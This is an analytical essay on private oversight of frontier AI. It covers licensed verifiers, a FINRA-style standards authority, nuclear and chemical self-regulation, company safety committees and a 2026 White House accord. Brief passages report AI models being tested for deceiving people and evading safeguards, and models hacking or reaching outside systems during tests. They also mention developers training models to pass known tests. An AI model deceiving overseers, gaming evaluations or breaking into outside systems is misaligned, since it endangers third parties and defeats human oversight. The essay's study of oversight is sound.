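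Audits can also fail because lawmakers require the wrong ones. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The group warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than the public.

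Supporters reply that licensing based on outcomes is the best way to get better tests. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 estimate that only 2 per cent of AI research was about safety. If every developer had to buy testing, investors would have a reason to fund it. A company whose tests missed serious problems would risk its licence, while one that found a cheaper and more reliable method could win clients. The government's experts could start with a general principle and make it more demanding as the science improved.

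This is a good reply when officials can count the harm. Suppose two private regulators have clients whose cars drive a total of 100 million miles per regulator, with 100 crashes under the first regulator and 200 under the second. If driving conditions are similar, the government can tell that the second regulator is doing worse, even if it doesn't understand either one's methods.

A clean record is much weaker evidence of good testing when the harm to be prevented is a catastrophe. Suppose lax testing would lead to one catastrophe every 50 years on average, and strict testing to one every 500. The chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe is about 82 per cent with lax testing and 98 per cent with strict testing. The government could therefore learn very little from a clean record about which kind of testing it had licensed. Officials would have to judge the quality of the tests,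 which is the technical work they hoped to leave to the market.

Price competition also weakens private regulators' incentive to improve. A company that invents a more accurate but more expensive test may lose clients unless officials recognise that it is better and require rivals to match it.

Officials could get better evidence by testing the verifiers themselves. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could try to break into drones that a private regulator oversees, to see whether the regulator's safeguards work. For frontier AI, officials could plant ten hidden weaknesses in a model and count how many each verifier finds. A verifier that finds two is probably worse than one that finds nine, at least at finding the kinds of weaknesses officials have thought of. The government could act on that result before anyone was hurt.

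## How would an industry self-regulator for AI work?

A self-regulator would have AI developers as members, unlike a licensed verifier, which sells them its services. In 2026 several heads of AI companies and some members of the Trump administration settled on FINRA, which polices American brokers, as the model for such a body.

### How FINRA polices brokers

A firm that wants to sell shares and bonds to the American public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and, with few exceptions, join FINRA. More than 3,000 firms belong. Their fees, which depend on their revenue, staff and trading, pay for most of FINRA's work.

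FINRA writes its own rules, but most need the SEC's approval, and the public can comment first. The SEC can also add to a rule or delete it. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that approved rules bind members with the force of law.

Suppose a broker trades heavily in a retired client's account just to earn commissions. FINRA's examiners visit every member firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. If they notice the trading and the firm disputes the charge, a panel hears the case, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can reduce or cancel the penalty but can't increase it.

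Expulsion is a severe penalty because firms must be members to deal with the public. Some brokers have challenged FINRA's powers in court.

FINRA's predecessor began with much less power. Congress authorised it in 1938 as a voluntary association, but staying out was expensive because members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another. William O. Douglas, who then chaired the SEC, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door. Congress gave the SEC much more control over the rules in 1975 and made membership compulsory in 1983. An article from the Cato Institute describes the SEC as having moved from this reserve role to direct involvement.

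Critics think FINRA is too soft on its members. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. If compliance costs a firm $20 million a year, and breaking the rules brings a $10 million fine every other year, the firm saves $15 million a year by breaking them.

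Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, and it used only public records, so FINRA may have had information that SLCG lacked. But an overseer that finds no high-risk firms among more than 3,000 should have to explain why.

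### From a government plan to a private one

The push for an AI self-regulator grew out of two government actions in June 2026. Export controls suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the government then pressed OpenAI to change a model before release. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight that month, and Google's plan copied FINRA's structure.

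Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the idea famous on 14 July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body supervised by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update it regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier", wherever it came from and whether its weights were open or closed. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Hassabis wanted the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, so that developers could not train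 their models to pass them.

Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough, or by when. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, saw the practical appeal of starting with volunteers but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. FINRA's history supports Bengio's concern, since its predecessor took 45 years to move from voluntary to compulsory rules.

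People who rarely agree responded favorably to the proposal. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar. The story, reprinted by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street firms, worried about cyberattacks, would help AI companies set the safety standards. The plan was with the White House chief of staff, and Trump had not yet reviewed it. It was not publicly known who would pay for the regulator, what tests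 it would run, or what the SEC would do. According to Thomas, the SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising self-regulators but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help build a weapon.

The White House drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, and the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. This account comes from The Information's sources, as summarised for Chinese readers by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

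OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The White House has since released a voluntary accord with some of the leading companies, which Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) also describes as a step towards self-regulation.

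### What the planned authority would do

According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made. These plans are more specific than most industry codes, and specific promises are much easier to check. For instance, "We will test for dangerous capabilities" could become a list of tests with a deadline for each.

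The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, but the working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this testing for the government, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. The group had not settled the membership rules either, though it did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round.

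The group had discussed well-known people for the top jobs, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the independent testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached all of them. Advisers like these could judge the quality of a test but could not make a company act on the result.

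| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided; no law requires it |
| Funding | Mostly members' fees | Not announced |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Rules | Most need the SEC's approval | The authority's own |
| Checking | FINRA's examiners | Outside auditors; the authority may also run tests |
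| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced |
| Appeals | The SEC, then federal courts | Not announced |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Not announced |

Stan reports that the companies modeled the authority on FINRA, but the plan leaves out the parts that give FINRA its power. A broker can't leave FINRA and stay in business, while an AI developer could leave the authority and immediately release its next model. The authority might embarrass the developer for leaving, and customers might care, but nothing in the reported plan would stop the release.

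The SEC can reject a weak rule written by FINRA. The authority has no such supervisor, so the only people able to object with any force to a weak rule may be the companies that wanted it weak. Rivals that agree on when to release their products may also violate antitrust law.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have a voluntary safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in 2023. According to 李, the companies want the authority to have more power to act than the Forum and to take part directly in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public worry.

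The authority's three founders make many of the most capable models, so it would cover much of the risk even if no one else joined. Each founder would also like to see the others inspected. Thomas argues that this gives a self-regulator a reason to enforce its rules, because every rule burdens some members less than others, and those members will want it applied. With only three members, though, each also knows that complaining about another may bring a complaint in return.

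### Nuclear power

The most encouraging precedent comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from the companies' fear that one more accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

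The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know what good work looks like and where people cut corners. They watch the operators for about two weeks and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO has announced the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among colleagues who knew the plant was putting them in danger.

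Besides shame, plants faced pressure from the industry's insurer, which considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that could close a plant. Rees thought INPO depended on having this regulator in the background.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the commission worked together. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the two top executives soon left. The company took INPO's advice seriously only once the plant was closed and losing money.

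American nuclear plants became more reliable. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

AI developers have some of the same interest in one another's safety, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring harsh restrictions on everyone. But electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they could share their best methods without losing customers to one another. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a model works. A developer may also hope that the public will blame only the company responsible.

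INPO keeps its reports from the public, which encourages plant staff to be frank. An AI authority would have to decide whether to do the same with incident reports. Secrecy might encourage members to report more incidents, but outsiders would then have to trust the authority's word that its members were improving.

### The chemical industry

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to principles and codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. Companies graded their own progress without outside checks, and in the early years the association expelled no one for doing badly.

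In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996, and weighted the emissions by how toxic each chemical was. Large plants and certain kinds of chemistry produce more waste, so King and Lenox estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. They then tracked whether facilities emitted more or less than that estimate over time, and compared members of Responsible Care with non-members.

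Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that firms had joined to gain a good reputation and then done little to earn it.

Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed in ways the study did not measure. The dirtiest firms may have had the most to gain from a better reputation and also the hardest plants to clean up. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, a worse result than the earlier study's. Both studies relied on emissions that the companies reported themselves, and neither measured the risk of another Bhopal, which was the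 reason for the programme. Still, they offer very little support for voluntary codes. The association later required its members to get outside certification.

Bhopal and Three Mile Island each frightened an entire industry, so fear alone can't explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had outside inspectors, an insurer that used its findings and a regulator that could close a plant. Responsible Care at first had none of these. The planned AI authority would have auditors, but so far it has no equivalent of the insurer or the regulator. If it launches in that form, its results are more likely to resemble Responsible Care's than INPO's, at least for expensive safety measures.

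### How to build a better one

Thomas would fix this with a statute. Every developer with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join, and a government supervisor would approve the rules. If the self-regulator were slow to act, the supervisor could order it to propose a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the proposal was inadequate. Like Douglas's shotgun, this power would give an industry that prefers to write its own rules a good reason to write adequate ones.

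Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats to keep companies from running the board. A new governor would need majority support from both the industry and independent sides. That should produce governors whom companies respect, but it also lets companies veto anyone they expect to be tough. A charge on firms that sell computing power would fund the regulator, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying.

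In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that a well-balanced board is enough. Nguyen has held a senior AI post at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi has held one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They note that FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors, but people still worry that the public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time.

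One proposal would divide the work among separately funded organisations. One would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would take no money from AI companies. The companies would instead pay for testing equipment and software shared by all evaluators, so that their results were comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. One suggested pairing is the RAND Corporation, which can handle classified research, and a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

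This would protect the definition of safety better than Thomas's board would, because a company can't threaten to cut off money it doesn't provide. But somebody else has to provide the money, and Nguyen and colleagues do not name a source. Congress is the obvious one, but it has given CAISI very little funding.

Their advice on access is easier to follow. Developers now give testers access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it for the next release. Nguyen and colleagues want multi-year contracts that tie the funding a company provides to access, including to models it uses only internally. A company then couldn't keep paying its dues and getting good publicity while quietly denying testers access.

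An AI self-regulator would have to protect dangerous secrets, a problem FINRA never had. An examiner can publish the finding that a broker is crooked, but terrorists would want the finding that a model can design a new pathogen. An organisation with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance who sees what: the public would get a rating, the developer the confidential findings, and cleared officials the dangerous details. They expect more findings to be classified if nobody sets these rules early.

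They also warn that a certificate for one version of a model means little after the developer changes the model, so they would certify the developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result. That makes sense for a product that changes every few weeks, but it has the same weakness as management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, because a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. Testers would have to keep checking the models as well.

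Their last recommendation is to reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. European and Asian regulators have little reason to accept a certificate from an association of American companies, and the public may not trust a body that tests AI models for bioweapons risks but ignores their effects on jobs and privacy.

### Lessons from financial crises

Graham Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulators could do part of the job but argues that they must never do all of it. His essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, warns of a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, objects that companies are using alarm about their own products to ask for more room to regulate themselves, and wants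 workers and civil society to have a say.

The 2008 crisis strongly supports this view. From 2004 the SEC supervised the largest American investment banks through a programme that they could join or leave as they liked, and five took part. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had sold themselves to avoid failing, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had put themselves under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said the crisis had made it abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". Because the supervisor was a government agency, the failure counts against voluntary participation rather than against private overseers.

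Companies selling bonds paid credit-rating agencies, the private firms that judge how safe bonds are, to rate them. The agencies gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that later collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues think this is the closest parallel to AI companies paying for their own evaluations.

Bernard Madoff's fraud is harder to use as an argument for either side. Madoff ran a member firm and had held senior posts in FINRA's predecessor, which examined the firm repeatedly without discovering that he was stealing from clients. But the SEC also missed the fraud, despite several detailed warnings. A public supervisor provides a second chance to catch a self-regulator's mistakes, though sometimes both miss them.

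Saule Omarova's *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (2011) argued that finance needed more self-regulation, although others concluded that it needed less. The industry as a whole would have to become responsible for preventing crises, and Omarova thought the law would have to create the incentives for this because banks lacked them. The law could do the same for AI. If a serious accident at one developer automatically cost every member money, for example through a shared compensation fund, the others would have a reason to watch it closely. The planned authority has no such arrangement.

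### Would it shut out smaller rivals?

Large companies can use safety rules to hurt their competitors. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI does need guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them. Cohere competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so both Gomez and those companies have an interest in the matter.

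The simplest way for a rule to burden a rival is to raise its costs. If testing a model costs $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on testing, while one with $50 million spends 20 per cent. A rule can also favour one kind of product. Suppose the authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a model if someone found a serious flaw. OpenAI could comply by shutting the model down on its servers, but a developer that had published its model's weights could not, because it has no control over the copies.

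Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to frontier models. Hassabis would exempt startups and universities whose models fall below the thresholds. Thomas wants the membership rules to include startups that build frontier models, so that they get a vote, and argues that anyone who can afford to train such a model can afford to have it tested. This is a good answer to the complaint about cost, as long as the threshold stays high.

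Keeping the threshold high creates a safety problem, however. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so a small company will soon be able to build a model as capable as today's best. If the authority raises its threshold as the frontier advances, that model will escape review, even though it may be as useful for making a weapon as when only three companies could build it. If the threshold stays where it is, the rules will reach more small companies every year. The authority could partly avoid this problem by using large members' fees to test small developers' models for free.

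Cheaper testing does not solve the problem of open weights. A rule that a developer must be able to withdraw its model would hurt Meta and help OpenAI, but it might also prevent a disaster. A rule that hurts a competitor is therefore not necessarily bad, but the competitors who benefit from it should not decide whether to adopt it. Thomas would let the government supervisor set both the membership threshold and the rules for open-weight models. The supervisor would test those models at public expense and keep a register of the ones that passed. Under the plan reported in September, the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are founding would set the membership threshold itself.

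## Can a company-appointed committee restrain the company?

A company can create its own overseer by appointing a few people to review its decisions and promising to listen to them. This does not require agreement among rivals, as the planned standards authority does, or action by lawmakers. But the company can often ignore the committee, cut its budget or abolish it.

### Five tests

Five things give a committee power over the company that created it:

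1. Fixed terms. Members are freer to make an unwelcome decision if the company can't dismiss them for it.
2. Money it controls. With its own budget, a committee can hire experts, and the company can't punish it by withholding funds.
3. Access to information. Members can't object to a problem that nobody has told them about.
4. The right to publish. Publicity can embarrass a company into changing a decision that the committee has no power to overrule.
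5. Authority to stop a release. Of the five, only this one works directly against a company that is determined to go ahead.

Authority to stop a release is of little use to committee members who learn about an alarming test result after the launch, or who expect the company to replace them for using that authority.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has good protections for its members' tenure and its funding. Members serve three-year terms, and Meta can't remove them for rulings it dislikes. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so it can't suddenly cut off the Board's funding. The Board is legally separate from Meta, but Wong notes that its funding still raises doubts about its long-term future. Meta decides whether to refill the trust when it runs low.

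The Board publishes its rulings with reasons, and Meta has to respond publicly to its recommendations. The Board's access to information is less secure. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that a Facebook programme called cross-check had shielded millions of prominent users from normal enforcement of its rules. Facebook had told the Board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming, which it had learned only through the newspaper's reporting.

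The Board's rulings on individual posts and accounts bind Meta, and some have been important. In May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

The Board's policy recommendations are only advisory, as in the Haifa video case. By its own count in December 2025, the Board had made more than 300, and Meta had implemented 75 per cent of them. That is a high proportion for advice, but the count treats a clearer notification to users as equal to a change in what billions of people may post. Meta may also have planned some of the changes anyway.

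The Board has had much less influence over Meta's strategy. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the Board criticised the company for making the changes hastily, but Meta kept them. The Board has never had authority over the release of Meta's AI models.

### Google's external council

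On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council that would meet four times that year to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

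The council would have failed most of the five tests, since it could only give advice and Google could end it with a blog post. But these weaknesses never had time to matter, because Google ended the council after nine days when employees, who had no formal role in it, objected to its membership. A committee can therefore lose the support of the people it needs because of who its members are, however good its rules are.

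### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, a power that the Oversight Board and Google's council lacked. The company created the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business and reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under those agreements the committee can demand safety measures as well as halt releases.

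The agreements make this power harder to take away quietly, because OpenAI made its promises to state officials who can go to court. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. But when the agreements took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Kolter did not, though he had the right to observe its meetings. The others had to judge the safety of products whose sales they also oversaw.

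The committee depends on the company's staff and managers for information. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If executives don't pass on warnings like these, a committee may approve a release without knowing that anyone objected.

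OpenAI's history also shows that formal authority can fail to restrain a company. In November 2023 its board, which then had full legal control, fired Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A committee that halted a valuable release might face the same pressure from staff and investors, although the 2023 dispute was about a person rather than a model.

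### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its outside overseers power over its board rather than over particular decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. In October 2026, its trustees were Neil Shah, a global health expert and the trust's chair; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. It also had a vacancy, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

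Trustees serve one-year terms, but they elect their own successors, so the company can't wait for a difficult trustee's term to end and appoint a friendlier one. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that trustees cannot directly own Anthropic stock. Outsiders have found the trust hard to assess. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the agreement that governs the trust was not public in early October, and the trust had no duty to make public filings.

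*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public and that the shares were trading by 20 November. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) describes how the filing gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote through a single share. That share also lets them elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

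On paper, the trust's directors outnumber the founders' four to three, but one of the four is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore freely fill only three seats, as many as the founders, and in a serious dispute the employees might choose the director with the deciding vote. Employees may know the company's safety problems better than anyone, but many own shares and so have a financial interest in the company.

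An empty seat can matter just as much. One of the trust's four board seats was vacant in October. Under the rules in force before the share sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken any tie among the remaining six directors. The trust could have removed that risk by filling the seat.

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model next week and the trustees think it is unsafe. The trust's clearest power is to choose directors, although the Swiss magazine Bilanz, in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes it as able to stop company decisions. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and another senior official decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and informed the board and the trust. Finding a new director takes much longer than a week, so the trustees would probably have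 to persuade the directors they had already chosen.

Those directors have some protection if they agree. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its board weigh a public mission against profit, so shareholders angry about a delayed release would find it harder to sue. They could still sell their shares, and the pressure for profits will probably test the company's commitment to its mission, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

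The trust's powers have no end date, but in 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards the majority, outside investors can't abolish the trust unless the founders join them. This protects the trust well against impatient investors but much less against founders who have changed their minds.

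### The White House accord

In September 2026 the White House asked the largest American developers to set up similar arrangements. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Google (Sundar Pichai), xAI (Elon Musk) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

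The text, much of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
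2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI, adds that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

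All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is also no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, release three models in the spring and receive its first report in the summer without missing a deadline.

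The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified to make an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or pay for a favourable report on a narrow set of risks, and claim to have kept the same promise as one that allowed a thorough inspection. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and reports that state what the assessor left out.

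Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind and could gain business from such requirements. But the wording of the accord supports the criticism, since "independent external auditor or evaluator" could describe almost any outside firm. Auditors may also go easy on the clients who pay them, and better qualifications would not solve that problem.

The administration argues that companies can act on safety without new regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and took it as evidence that an industry divided over safety could govern itself. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Huang sees no conflict between safety and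 innovation because he thinks safety is how companies earn trust.

Amodei, the Anthropic chief, was more cautious. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes him as saying that the companies and the president could "win safely" if they did this right, but he also told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law later might make sense.

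There is a reasonable argument for starting with the accord. It includes Meta and xAI, while the planned standards authority has only three founders, and the accord took effect without a vote in Congress. Journalists and legislators can also check in January whether the companies have met its deadlines. If they haven't, the case for binding rules will be stronger.

The board committees themselves do well on only one of the five tests. They should receive plenty of information, because staff and auditors report to them. But the accord does not give their members fixed terms or a budget, let them publish their findings, or mention any power to stop a release. Making sure the company fixes a problem could include delaying a model until the problem is fixed, though a company could also release the model and promise a fix later.

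The independence of these committees will also vary between companies. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace any of its directors. A committee of those directors can question his decisions, but its members would risk losing their seats if they blocked one.

### What committees have changed

| Body | Terms | Money | Information | Publication | Power to stop a release |
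|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Three years, renewable | A trust that Meta funds | Depends on Meta's answers | Publishes its rulings | None |
| Google's council | Google ended it after nine days | No budget announced | Never met | Never published anything | None |
| OpenAI's committee | Members are foundation directors | No separate budget announced | Company briefings and test results | Keeps its proceedings confidential | Yes |
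| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One year; trustees elect successors | Trustees can't directly own company stock | Safety reports, under the 2024 policy | No duty to make public filings | Indirect, through directors |
| Accord's board committees | Left to each company | Left to each company | Reports from staff and auditors | Left to each company | Not mentioned |

Most of the changes that outsiders can confirm are small. The Oversight Board has restored posts, added labels and made Meta explain its penalties. These decisions matter to the people involved, but Meta gives up little by following them.

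Committees have occasionally influenced whole products. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, agreed in 2019 not to put facial recognition on its cameras after its AI ethics board advised against it. In 2022 a majority of the same board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers, but Axon announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project at about the same time. The board had no veto, but its members could resign publicly, and customers and reporters paid attention. Resigning in protest works best the first time, because the resignations left Axon with few experienced critics on its board.

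None of the AI developers' committees is publicly known to have stopped the release of a model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but presented that as the company's decision rather than the trust's. OpenAI's committee may have acted in private. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

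## Do private bodies act faster than governments?

Supporters of private oversight usually say that private bodies act faster than governments. Marcus argued in *Jumpstarting AI Governance* (2023) that legislation can take many years, whereas a new centre funded by philanthropists could "move swiftly". The centre planned to offer governments ready-made tools and practices for auditing AI. But each government would still have had to adopt them, so even if the centre finished its work quickly, that work could have taken years to have any effect.

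An overseer's speed can refer to how long it takes to set up the overseer, write a rule, check a system, or act on what the check finds. The same overseer can be fast by one of these measures and very slow by another.

### The pacing problem

The legal scholar Gary Marchant helped to popularise the term "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that the gap is widening both because science and technology have sped up in recent decades and because legal and ethical oversight has slowed down.

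Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes how this gap leaves some problems under outdated rules and others without meaningful oversight. An AI law that covers only models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power becomes outdated when developers learn to build equally capable models with less. A law that covers only released models leaves a company free to use a dangerous model internally.

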